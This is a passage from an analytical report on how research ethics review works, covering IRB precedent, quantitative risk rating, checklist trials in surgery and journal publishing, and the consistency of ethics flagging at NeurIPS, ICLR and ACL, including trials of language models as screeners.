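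It is hard to decide which cases are alike, as an example that Andrew Hedrick, a protocol analyst at Ohio State University, gave Relias Media shows. A board might reasonably regard an online survey of hospital patients as anonymous if it collects only age, gender, ethnicity and number of children. Adding a postcode might make some respondents identifiable. A search for earlier anonymous surveys would find the first study and could mislead a board reviewing the second. Hedrick also warned that decisions made years ago may no longer fit current technology. For the flaw-finding test, an approval given when models rarely found serious flaws would be a poor guide to testing a model that finds them routinely.

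Following precedent can also spread one board's mistake to every board that relies on its decision. Complaints will not reliably expose such mistakes, because nobody is likely to complain that an approval came too easily. Hedrick said that it is usually researchers who alert staff to an inconsistency, when a board demands changes it did not ask for in a similar study.

### Rating research risks against everyday ones

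US regulations treat a study's risks as minimal if they do not exceed those of daily life or routine examinations. Boards mostly apply this standard by intuition. In a survey of IRB chairs, 23% thought an allergy skin test posed minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% more than that. Rid, Emanuel and Wendler (2010), who cite the survey in *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, proposed a method with four steps:

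1. List the harms that the research procedure could cause.
2. Place each harm on a seven-level scale of severity. The levels are negligible (such as a bruise), small (a cold), moderate (a simple fracture), significant (a torn knee ligament), major (loss of a finger), severe (paraplegia) and catastrophic (death).
3. Estimate how likely each harm is and note the strength of the evidence. Fewer than 100 observations count as weak evidence and more than 1,000 as strong, unless the data have other faults. Expert opinion is always weak.
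4. Compare each likelihood with that of an equally severe harm in an everyday activity that people accept. If none of the research harms is more likely, the risks do not exceed those of the activity.

Rid and colleagues worked through two procedures themselves. The table gives some of their estimates per 100,000 people.

| Severity | Everyday activity | Allergy skin test | Liver biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
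| Moderate | 70 (fracture or dislocation, surfing contest) | 2 to 5 | 160 to 733 (bleeding that needs a transfusion) |
| Significant | 8 (torn ligament, sports practice) | 2 to 5 | 12 to 22 (perforated gallbladder) |
| Catastrophic | 0.2 (death, riskier car trip) | About 0 (one reported case) | 0 to 40 (death) |

By this standard, the skin test poses minimal risk and the biopsy does not. Seventy per cent of the chairs had rated the skin test as more than minimal risk, although the survey covered research on children and the calculation covered healthy adults.

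Readers can check a board's risk estimates if it writes the numbers down, but not if it relies on intuition. Rid and colleagues list perforation of the colon among the biopsy harms that are more likely than their everyday equivalents, but they estimate its risk at 4 in 100,000, half their figure for the everyday equivalent, a torn ligament. The error does not change their conclusion.

The comparison with everyday risks is the weak point. The figures come from a surfing contest, sports practice and a car trip, and few people's ordinary day includes all of them. A committee that used a day of office work instead would probably set a much lower limit for fractures and might reject what another committee accepts. Rid and colleagues leave the choice open so that a committee can apply whatever standard its regulations set. Other researchers have not settled it either. *Assessing Risk Thresholds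 in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)*, a paper on studies that deliberately infect volunteers, cites a review in which fewer than 0.2% of reported cases involved serious adverse events. It contrasts this with a "1 percent standard" that the bioethicist David Resnik derived from medical procedures, activities and occupations.

The method has barely been tested. A few physicians, a nurse and a philosopher independently rated the severity of the harms in the two examples. They rarely disagreed, and when they did, their ratings usually differed by no more than one level and they settled the difference by discussion. This is encouraging for the severity ratings, but the raters were few and worked with the method's designers. Rid and colleagues left trials with trained committees to future work, and none seems to have appeared.

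They also suggest that a designated committee rate each common procedure once, so that not every IRB has to do the calculation. Local boards would only need to check whether anything at their own site changed the rating. In support, they cite a 1998 finding that some American boards had as little as eight minutes for a new protocol.

### Scoring the parts before the whole

A committee can also divide the judgement by activity. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* describes component analysis, a method devised by Charles Weijer and Paul Miller in which a committee evaluates each procedure in a study separately. The benefit of one procedure cannot justify the risk of another, so a trial of a useful drug could not include an unnecessary biopsy on the strength of the drug's benefit. Under the same rule, the group in the flaw-finding test could not use the value of its scores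 to justify releasing the steering software. The release would need enough value of its own.

Some of the best evidence for separate scores comes from job interviews. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman recalls redesigning the interviews that the Israeli army used to assess recruits. Interviewers had been forming a general impression, which predicted soldiers' later performance very poorly. He had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before moving to the next. The sum of the six scores predicted performance much better than the old impressions had, though still far from perfectly. The interviewers resented the procedure, so he also let them give an overall intuitive score at the end. This score was about as accurate as the sum, so intuition seemed to work once the interviewers had collected the facts. Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) pooled 111 estimates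 of agreement between interviewers and found more agreement where interviews were more structured.

Interviewers could eventually learn how the recruits performed, but hazard reviewers rarely get such feedback. The evidence from research review is also less favourable. The dual-use questions did not change the iGEM students' average risk ratings, and the committee members in Plous and Herzog's study agreed only about the animals' pain, the one aspect for which they had detailed criteria. Splitting a judgement into parts may therefore do little unless the form also defines what each score means.

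Separate scores are still useful for finding out what people disagree about. In this invented example, two reviewers assess the steering software and use Rid and colleagues' seven levels for severity:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity if an attacker uses the software | Major | Major |
| Chance that it helps an attacker within a year | 2% | 40% |
| Verdict on release | Approve | Refuse |

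The scores show that both reviewers take the harm equally seriously and disagree about one fact, which an experiment or a security specialist might help to settle. From the verdicts alone, B might just look more cautious. Rid and colleagues likewise say that a disagreement about likelihood calls for better data, while a disagreement about severity calls for a closer look at the harm itself. The scores are only useful in this way if the reviewers write them down before hearing each other's views.

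### Surgical checklists

The most famous checklist study tested a 19-item list from the World Health Organization, which surgical teams went through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. Behaviour also changed, but only partly. The share of operations in which teams carried out all six of the safety steps measured rose from 34% to 57%.

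Ontario later encouraged all its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes in the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The adjusted risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the adjusted risk of complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could easily explain both differences. The odds of death may have fallen by up to a fifth or risen slightly, but the data are not compatible with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

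Neither study had a control group, so something else may have changed at the same time. The eight hospitals had agreed to take part in a research project, while Ontario's were responding to a policy. The eight hospitals' patients also died about twice as often as Ontario's to begin with, which left more room for improvement. A team that introduces a checklist because it wants to change how it works may use it differently from one that has been told to introduce it. An organisation that makes a hazard checklist compulsory will be in a position more like Ontario's.

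### Trials in research publishing

Medical journals have tested checklists in trials that randomised manuscripts. These trials resemble hazard review because both involve documents that reviewers read and authors revise.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a checklist based on the ARRIVE guidelines, which list what a report of an animal experiment should contain. The researchers worked with the journal *PLOS ONE* to randomise 1,689 manuscripts, and for half of them the journal asked authors to complete the checklist by giving the page on which each item appeared. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. Pairs of trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper belonged to, then scored the 672 accepted papers.

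No paper in either group complied fully. The typical paper met 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group. Only one of the 38 items, the description of how the animals were kept, improved by more than chance could explain. It appeared in 74% of the checklist papers and 52% of the others. The request also added three days to the typical manuscript's time in the editorial office.

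The checklist may have had a small general effect. Papers in the checklist group reported 29 of the 38 items at least slightly more often than papers in the other group, and six less often, although these differences are not independent because they come from the same papers. In the checklist group, 42% of papers reported whether the researchers had assigned animals to groups at random, compared with 29% in the other group, a difference that Hair and colleagues did not test formally. In both groups, 19% of papers reported whether the assessors had been blinded to the treatment.

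The trial also shows how hard it can be to apply a list. Hair and colleagues turned the guidelines into 108 questions and required assessors to pass a training course. Kappa between two assessors was 0.90 on whether the title named the species, but −0.03, no better than chance, on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. Kappa can be low even when assessors mostly agree, if nearly every paper gets the same answer. But an item will not make reviewers consistent if trained assessors cannot agree on whether a paper satisfies it.

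Journals can also give the list to peer reviewers. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) ran two randomised trials of this approach in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. Reviewers received an email that listed ten important and often neglected items, briefly explained each, and asked them to check the manuscript and request anything missing. The outcome was the share of the ten items that the published article reported adequately.

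| Type of manuscript | Published articles | With reminder | Without reminder | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of clinical trials | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Plans for clinical trials | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

The reminder made no clear difference, even for trial plans, where more than half of the items were inadequate. Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers may not have wanted another task, or may have known the guidelines no better than the authors did. Authors may also have ignored reviewers who pointed out missing items. A published article cannot show which of these happened, though the team had collected some of the reviewers' comments to find out.

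A more labor-intensive check did improve reporting. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) describes a small trial in which a researcher who knew the guidelines well checked eight items in each of 12 manuscripts. He then sent the authors specific requests, such as naming the exact method they had used to generate a random sequence, and included a model sentence. Another 12 manuscripts had ordinary peer review. After revision, the checked manuscripts reported an average of 7.0 items adequately, compared with 5.7 for the others. After adjustment for starting scores, the difference was 1.43 items (confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58), or about 18% of the list.

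The trial covered one journal and one expert, who spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript. Six of the 24 manuscripts, three from each group, were rejected and never revised, and the team gave them assumed scores. Worse manuscripts got higher scores, because the team counted rejecting a badly reported study as a success. Each group had the same number of rejections, so the assumption did not plainly favour either. Speich and colleagues also cite an earlier randomised trial in which an extra expert reviewer improved reporting.

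A checklist might do more if authors had it while they were still writing. In an earlier trial, students who used a writing tool in a supervised session produced more complete text. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, tested a similar approach under ordinary conditions. They randomised 130 authors to receive either an article template with a guideline's items built in or just a recommendation to use the guideline. Only 37 returned a manuscript. Those with the template reported 57% of items completely and the others 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. With so few manuscripts, the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. The dropouts show that giving people a tool at the right moment doesn't guarantee they will finish the task.

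### The charge of box-ticking

Critics of checklists say that people fill them in without doing the work they describe. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies*, which examined how researchers reported their efforts to replace, reduce and refine the use of animals, provides some direct evidence of this. In 18 of 250 studies from 2018, the researchers claimed to comply with the ARRIVE guidelines, but none came close. Three included a completed checklist, and the checklists did not match the papers. Authors had marked important matters such as the animals' health as "not relevant" or left them out. Three checklists are too few to show how common this is, but the *PLOS ONE* trial had a similar result. More than 90% of the authors in the checklist group returned a completed form, but this hardly improved their papers.

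An author may tick an item out of carelessness, but may also do so in good faith because its meaning is unclear. The assessors' disagreements suggest that some items were unclear. Some gaps also cannot be closed at the end of a project. An author can easily add a sentence about cages and feeding, but if nobody calculated a sample size before the experiment, an honest author can only admit it.

Some authors did act on the list, as the improvement in reports of how animals were kept shows. Hair and colleagues also mention a non-randomised study of ten *Nature* journals, where reporting improved more than at comparable journals after the editors made a different checklist compulsory at the first revision. In Blanco's trial, authors in both groups had submitted a checklist with every manuscript. The expert used it to find the relevant passages, and reporting improved when he compared the answers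 with the text and wrote back. In the *PLOS ONE* trial, nobody compared the checklist answers with the text. This suggests that a checklist is much more useful when someone verifies the answers than when it is taken as proof that the author has done the work, though no trial has compared the same list with and without verification.

### Effects that carry over to hazard review

A checklist can probably prevent omissions in hazard review too, if the items are specific and someone checks the answers. Researchers can answer "Have you considered misuse?" with just a yes, whereas reviewers can check the plan against the answer to "Which files will you release, on what date, and who will have told the software's maintainers by then?" A short list seems better than a long one, and Hair and colleagues recommend concentrating on the few items that matter most. AI conferences such as NeurIPS already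 ask authors to complete checklists, but the publishing trials give little reason to expect much from the form alone.

At the 87 minutes per check in Blanco's trial, checking 500 projects a year would take one person about 725 hours, or some 18 working weeks. Checking answers to hazard questions would probably take longer, because the expert in that trial only had to find out whether a statement was present, while a hazard reviewer also has to judge whether it is true. An organisation with many projects would have to reserve these checks for the ones that most need them. Sending ordinary reviewers a reminder takes almost no time, but two randomised trials found no clear benefit from it.

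Haynes and colleagues reported fewer deaths after surgical teams adopted a checklist, but that result does not transfer to hazard review. The teams used the list at the time of surgery, many of its items concerned steps already known to protect patients, and the researchers could count deaths. Hazard reviewers have few precautions known to work and can rarely count the harm. The publishing trials measured only whether papers contained certain information, not harm. A board that adopts a hazard form could therefore measure whether its reviews became more complete or consistent, but it would have no comparable evidence that they made research safer.

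Only part of Rid and colleagues' method can be applied to AI research. Reviewers can list harms and rate severity separately from likelihood. But they usually don't have thousands of earlier cases from which to estimate likelihood, so nearly every estimate would count as weak evidence under the method's rules. The severity scale stops at the death of a participant, so it would need more levels to cover cases like the flaw-finding group's software, which could affect thousands of organisations. Rid and colleagues also gave no examples of social or economic harms, because these depend so much on context, yet reviewers of AI research have to consider many such harms.

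A file of past decisions may suit hazard review well, although nobody has shown that it makes boards more consistent. AI research has few settled cases, so a board that starts now can write each case summary during the review, which proved necessary in the IRB pilot. Each entry should record what the model could do at the time, so that later reviewers can tell when the case is out of date.

These tools are little help with hazards that their designers did not foresee, and reviewers who have completed every line may feel that they have finished. A blank space at the end for the most serious harm missing from the form would at least make them look for one, though no trial has tested whether they would find it.

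## Ethics review at AI conferences

NeurIPS has sent some submissions to ethics reviewers since 2020. This review happens only after the research is complete, but the conference puts thousands of papers a year through the same process. In 2021, its organisers had two separate committees review the same papers, repeating on a larger scale a test that NeurIPS had run in 2014, before it had ethics review.

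### How a paper reaches an ethics reviewer

The current handbook of NeurIPS (2026) describes these steps:

1. The authors complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact, and attach it to the paper. Answering "no" to a question does not normally count against them.
2. Technical reviewers, whose main job is to judge the science, also answer a question about ethics. They can report no concern or a very minor one, a clear major concern, or a major concern on which they want a specialist's opinion. In the last case they choose from eight categories, such as discrimination, environmental impact, and safety and security.
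3. Choosing one of the eight categories flags the paper, which means that it goes to specialist ethics reviewers. They comment on the risks and suggest remedies, and the authors can reply.
4. The technical reviewers and the area chair, who manages the paper's review, consider these comments when they decide whether to recommend the paper.
5. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. In extreme cases the programme chairs, who run the whole review, can reject it on ethical grounds however good the science is.

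Ethics review covers much more than hazard. In 2021, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 52 papers for inappropriate applications, 51 for privacy and security, 47 for research integrity and 34 for bias or discrimination, with some papers in several categories. NeurIPS has published agreement figures only for all these concerns combined, so it is unknown whether reviewers agree more or less often about hazard alone.

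The flaw-finding test would fall under safety and security, but it might never reach a specialist. Under the handbook, reviewers should deal with clear concerns themselves, such as a paper's failure to discuss dual-use implications. If two reviewers were equally worried about the steering software, one might therefore flag the paper while the other might only ask the authors to add a discussion of misuse.

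### The same 882 papers before two committees

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the 2021 experiment, which they ran as that year's programme chairs. They duplicated a random 10% of submissions, assigned each twice the usual number of reviewers, and split the reviewers at random between the original and the copy. Each version had its own area chair. The committees did not know that their papers had been duplicated. The authors found out just before the first reviews came back and had to respond to each set of reviews separately. By then, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

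The experiment's main purpose was to compare acceptance decisions. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Because the same review form included the ethics flag, the experiment also served as a noise audit of the ethics flags.

| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
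|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

The committees made the same decision about whether to flag a paper for 843 of the 882 papers (95.6%). Almost all of this agreement comes from papers that neither committee flagged. If the committees had flagged the same numbers of papers at random, they would have agreed on 95.0%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503), or about 0.11. On acceptance, the committees agreed on 77% of papers, compared with 65% expected by chance, so kappa was about 0.34. After adjusting for chance, the committees were less consistent about ethics than about acceptance, even though their raw agreement on ethics was higher.

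The two committees' flags still overlapped more than chance would predict. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of 0.6 papers, and an overlap of three or more only about 2% of the time. A paper flagged by one committee was about six times as likely as any other paper to be flagged by the other. But these estimates depend on the three papers that both committees flagged. Kappa would have been 0.02 with an overlap of one and 0.25 with an overlap of six.

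Each committee flagged only about one in eight of the papers that the other had flagged. Some of those flags were false alarms, so a committee's chance of noticing a real problem was probably better than one in eight. The table does not show which flags were justified, so we cannot use it to work out how much better.

With two committees per paper, a conference can choose how to combine their flags. Sending specialists every paper that either committee flagged would have given them 42 papers, nearly twice as many as one committee flagged. Requiring both flags would have given them 3. The stricter rule would have removed most false alarms, but also every problem that only one committee had noticed. At this stage a missed problem is usually the worse error, because a specialist can dismiss a false alarm but never sees a paper that isn't sent on.

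Reviewers on the same committee rarely flagged the same paper either. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, and that only eight were flagged by more than one reviewer. Nearly all submissions had at least three reviewers. Random flagging at the same rate would have produced about three such papers, so agreement was again above chance, but weak. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than the duplicated papers provide, since a reviewer who sees that a colleague has flagged a paper has little reason to flag it again.

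### Agreement between the specialists

The conference had recruited 105 ethics reviewers and aimed to give each flagged paper two with relevant expertise. It managed this for 202 papers. For 61% of them, at least one of the two saw no ethical issue, and in 42% of those cases the other one did see an issue. This implies the following split:

| Opinion of the two ethics reviewers | Share of papers |
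|---|---|
| Both saw an issue | 39% |
| One saw an issue | 26% |
| Neither saw an issue | 35% |

The specialists therefore agreed on about 74% of the papers. If neither member of a pair was systematically stricter, each saw no issue in about 48% of papers, which gives a chance agreement of 50% and a kappa of about 0.49. If one member had been stricter in every disagreement, kappa would have risen only to 0.52.

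The specialists' kappa of 0.49 is much higher than the technical reviewers' 0.11, but the two groups had different tasks. The specialists saw only papers that someone had already flagged, and on average they found an issue in about half of them, while the technical reviewers had to pick out a few papers from hundreds. The second specialist to review a paper may also have been able to read the first one's comments. The specialists did not review a sample of unflagged papers, so it is unknown whether they would have agreed as well on those, or how many problems they would have found.

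The specialists disagreed more often about whether the authors had responded adequately. On about 35% of the papers, one specialist thought the authors had failed to acknowledge the issue and the other thought they had acknowledged it well enough. So even when both ethics reviewers see an issue, authors may not know whether they need to change anything.

Some of this disagreement may come from hurried reading. The organisers had hoped that ethics reviewers could use the authors' checklist to find the relevant passages, but the checklist was not enough. It was hard to judge a paper without reading all of it, and time was short. Expertise was also uneven. Of the 105 specialists, 92 knew about bias and discrimination and only 13 knew about legal compliance, though reviewers flagged 34 papers for the former and 28 for the latter.

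### Papers that no reviewer flagged

The weakest stage was choosing which papers to send to ethics review. Late in the 2021 process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that should have been sent but had not been. Some used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Others were about surveillance or generating realistic faces and voices. Bengio and colleagues give no total and note that missed papers are hard to count, because nobody knows how many the search also missed.

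*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) also treats missed papers as a predictable drawback of this design. It points out that when a conference has a separate ethics committee, only that committee needs thorough training in the ethics guidelines. But the committee can apply its expertise only to papers that less thoroughly trained reviewers send to it.

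Keyword search would remove one source of inconsistency, since the same search always produces the same list. It works best for things with a fixed name, such as a withdrawn dataset, and less well for hazards that depend on what a project does. A search for "vulnerability" would find the flaw-finding test, but also many papers on defending software. It would miss a paper on a cheaper way to train models, which could spread a dangerous ability even if the paper contained no alarming words. Lists of dangerous pathogens are also consistent, but they too can miss hazards that depend on what a project does.

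The search also came late in the review, when specialists had little time left. Bengio and colleagues recommended that future chairs search systematically and early, and send the papers they found straight to ethics review. Reviewers' flags and the search would then each catch some of what the other missed.

### What happened to flagged papers

When ethics reviewers found an issue in 2021, they often just asked the authors to reflect on it and discuss it in the paper. In other cases they asked for new experiments, a different dataset or limits on sharing code. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors took specific measures, and all eight eventually appeared in the programme. They rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically make the changes before the final version was due. With an earlier review, that paper might have been accepted.

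Prunkl and colleagues report that in the 2020 pilot, 13 papers went to ethics advisers, and the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statements or removed problematic data. The pilot covered only flagged papers with strong technical reviews, while in 2021 every flagged paper went to ethics review. The fall from four rejections among 13 papers to one among 265 is therefore poor evidence that the chairs had become more lenient.

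In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of papers flagged for ethics review, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. This gap does not show that ethics review kept out harmful work, because some reviewers had flagged papers they disliked for other reasons, such as badly presented results, and those papers would have had a lower chance of acceptance anyway. In its current handbook, NeurIPS tries to keep judgements of quality and ethics separate by asking reviewers not to lower a paper's score before ethics review if they are also flagging it for a major concern.

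Authors may do little about an ethics flag once a conference has rejected their paper. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied this at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews of both rejected and accepted papers. Reviewers flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, although the conference also grew in those years. The team found later public versions of 446 withdrawn or rejected papers, compared each with its earlier version, and classified the changes made in response to the ethical concern.

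| Change related to the concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| None that the team could observe | 217 |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 |
| Procedures, such as consent or release of data | 14 |
| Methods, such as the data or experiments | 5 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |

In 83% of cases, the authors left the relevant methods and procedures unchanged. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version.

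The 83% figure overstates how often authors ignored a real problem. At NeurIPS in 2021, both specialists saw no issue in about a third of the flagged papers they reviewed. If ICLR's flags were similar, many authors had nothing to fix. The study also could not include projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Only three of the 25 researchers the team invited agreed to be interviewed, so their explanations may not be typical. One called review "an editorial process", and another compared it to a coin flip.

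Authors who resubmit a flagged paper unchanged to another conference will often avoid a second flag. In the NeurIPS experiment, one committee flagged only about 13% of the papers that the other had flagged. If the same rate applied to resubmissions, about seven in eight unchanged papers would not be flagged again. Nishi and colleagues want conferences to require authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence. An independent ethics reviewer would then examine the concern without seeing the earlier review. This would keep the second judgement independent while ensuring that someone looked at the issue again, but a mistaken flag at one conference would also lead to a review at the next.

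### Better flags and fewer false alarms

In 2022, NeurIPS tried to make the process more consistent by updating its guidelines, adding a list of withdrawn datasets and publishing a draft code of ethics. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track, which excludes the datasets and benchmarks track. For 115 of these, reviewers had not chosen any category of concern. The ethics chairs had to check those 115 by hand and found no apparent issue in 103. The form also had no space for reviewers to explain their reasons, and several said they did not understand what the flag was for. The chairs again ran a keyword search and again found papers with clear ethical issues that reviewers had missed.

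Flags in the datasets track were more often justified. Reviewers flagged 81 papers there, and ethics review confirmed an issue in 31. Of these, two had minor issues and 25 had serious ones. The ethics chairs advised the conference to reject the other four or accept them only conditionally. Questions about consent, privacy and data collection are often more concrete than questions about future misuse, which may help explain the difference.

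From 2023, main-track reviewers had to name at least one area of concern when they flagged a paper. NeurIPS (2023) reported that reviewers flagged 3.2% of main-track papers that year, down from 3.5% in 2022, and suggested that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But flag rates are a poor measure of how ethical a field is when the form keeps changing, and the new form may explain the fall. The same report shows that 80 of the 362 papers flagged in 2022 had no area of concern. Without them, the 2022 rate would have been 2.7%, and the rate would have risen in 2023. The size of the change is also uncertain, because the 2022 chairs had counted 419 flagged papers, not 362.

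Not all other conferences have adopted these lessons. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) includes the form that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used in 2026. Reviewers who flag a paper on this form do not have to name an area of expertise or explain their concern. The form still gives plagiarism as an example of an ethics issue. In 2021, Bengio and colleagues called the inclusion of plagiarism on the NeurIPS form a mistake because it sent misconduct cases to people who were not supposed to handle them.

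The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, requires reviewers to give a justification when they flag a paper for ethics review. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024), in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, write that a "huge majority" of flagged papers had an empty justification or an entry such as "N/A". Reviewers also flagged papers for lacking an ethics section, using human annotators or dealing with a sensitive topic, none of which is enough on its own to justify a full ethics review.

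The same guidelines tell reviewers to look for an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This lets reviewers ignore routine matters, but it could also make them overlook a danger the whole field has come to accept. If many groups already released software like the flaw-finding group's, a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the group's release was within the norm, even if each release helped attackers.

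ACL deals with false alarms by having ethics chairs screen the flags before specialists see them. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers for its 2024 conference, and the chairs decided that 75 needed full review. About 20 of those dropped out because authors withdrew them or the conference rejected them without review. One ethics reviewer and one chair then judged each remaining paper. They found no issue in one paper, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four.

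Only one of those 56 papers turned out to have no issue, so the screening seems to have removed nearly all the false alarms. But the chairs took part in both the screening and the final verdicts, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears. It is also unknown how many of the papers they screened out had real problems, and screening cannot catch papers that reviewers never flagged.

Papers found to have major issues could still be accepted. In ACL's system, authors first obtain reviews and then decide whether to submit the paper to a particular conference. Seven of the papers with major issues were submitted to the 2024 conference, which accepted three after considering the authors' replies and the recommendations of senior area chairs. Only one of the four papers that the ethics committee wanted to reject was submitted, and the conference rejected it. The other three could still be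 submitted elsewhere.

For a case like the flaw-finding test, the ethics committee recommends that researchers tell companies about vulnerabilities in their products before publication and give them time to make repairs. Under the NeurIPS code, authors should likewise follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. This guidance would support the reviewer who wanted the group to notify maintainers first, but it would not settle whether the group should release the steering software.

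For the 2025 conference, ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* set a target of screening flags within 48 hours and assigning two ethics reviewers to each paper where possible. It also told the chairs to compile statistics for a public report. If those statistics included how often the two reviewers agreed, they could be compared with the NeurIPS figures from 2021.

Conferences must also decide how to handle late concerns. ACL advises organisers to set aside two to three weeks for ethics review and enforce a strict deadline for flags. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) planned a two-week main period, followed by about three weeks for emergency requests. A strict deadline protects the specialists' time, but organisers who enforce it need another way to handle serious hazards noticed after it has passed.

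### Language models as screeners

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference received 21,575 submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020. A language model could check every submission for ethical problems, including those that no keyword search would find. No published study seems to have measured how accurately models identify conference papers that need ethics review, but the available studies test related tasks.

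*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, by Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, tested LLMs as ethics reviewers in 2025. The test used one proposal, for a study of online videos in which children promote beauty products. Two trained ethicists reviewed it independently, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times with nearly the same instructions. Two of the researchers then sorted the concerns in all 12 reports into distinct issues.

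One ethicist raised five issues and the other ten, with only three in common: bias in the data, privacy, and the vulnerability of the children. All ten model reports included those three, as well as whether the researchers could justify collecting the videos without consent, which only one ethicist had raised. Several model reports mentioned data security, which neither ethicist did. Two of the ethicists' points were missing from the model reports: the environmental impact of AI tools and whether the study legally counted as research on human subjects.

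The result suggests that a model can reliably find the obvious issues, but the proposal was about children's data, where those issues are easy to see. The result does not show that the extra issues were important, since there was no agreed correct answer. Both models averaged 7.6 issues, and Hey and colleagues suspected that this reflected the usual length of a model's answer more than the proposal. A model that finds seven or eight concerns in every paper would be useless for deciding which papers to flag. Newer models may do better, but that needs testing.

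Reports from one model can also agree because they all miss the same issue. All five GPT-4o reports raised bias in the selection of subjects, but none of the five Claude reports did. A conference that used only Claude would have received five consistent reports with no sign of the omission. Using two different models would reveal such gaps, though models trained on similar text may still miss the same issues.

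Other trials tested narrower jobs. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* describes a trial at NeurIPS 2024 in which a model checked submissions against the author checklist and only the authors saw the results. This may help authors fix omissions, but the trial did not test whether the model could choose papers for specialist review. In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract information about risks, benefits and study design from Japanese clinical research documents. A reviewer needs that information to decide whether the risks are acceptable, but extracting it is a separate task.

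The results for judging whole papers are discouraging. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared several ways of using language models to predict ICLR acceptance decisions. The best reached a kappa of 0.112, and only one was more accurate than rejecting every paper, by 0.3 percentage points. The NeurIPS experiment suggests that the human decisions were noisy, which limits how well any method could match them. These figures concern scientific quality, and a model might be better or worse at recognising hazards.

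Ethics screening would have the same problem with rare cases. Suppose that 3% of 21,575 papers, or about 647, need ethics review, and that a model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag about 518 papers that need review and 1,046 that don't. If two specialists reviewed each flagged paper, and each specialist took five papers, the most NeurIPS asks of them, the conference would need about 626 specialists. NeurIPS had 396 ethics reviewers in 2023. A conference would therefore need either chairs to screen the model's flags, as ACL's chairs do with flags raised by people, or a model with far fewer false alarms.

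Reviewers could also use a model while making the decision themselves. NeurIPS (2026) set up an experiment that randomly assigned reviewers, paper by paper, to work without a model, with one they could use freely, or with one that gave more structured guidance. The experiment concerns peer review in general, but the NeurIPS form includes the ethics question, so comparing answers across the three groups would show whether a model leads reviewers to flag more papers or different ones. To learn whether reviewers flagged the right papers, the organisers would also need specialists to read a sample of unflagged papers.

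## Review of AI research in universities and AI companies

Universities and companies can ask about hazards before a project starts because they control the money, computers and staff, whereas conference reviewers see it only once it is finished. At universities, IRBs do not review most AI projects because the projects have no human participants, and researchers whose projects do have participants often report no review either. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to read recent papers from NeurIPS and AAAI, another large AI conference. About 9% of the papers involved collecting new data from people. Of these, 54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI reported an independent ethical review. Some researchers may have had approval without mentioning it, and researchers disagree about whether paid online workers who label data count as participants.

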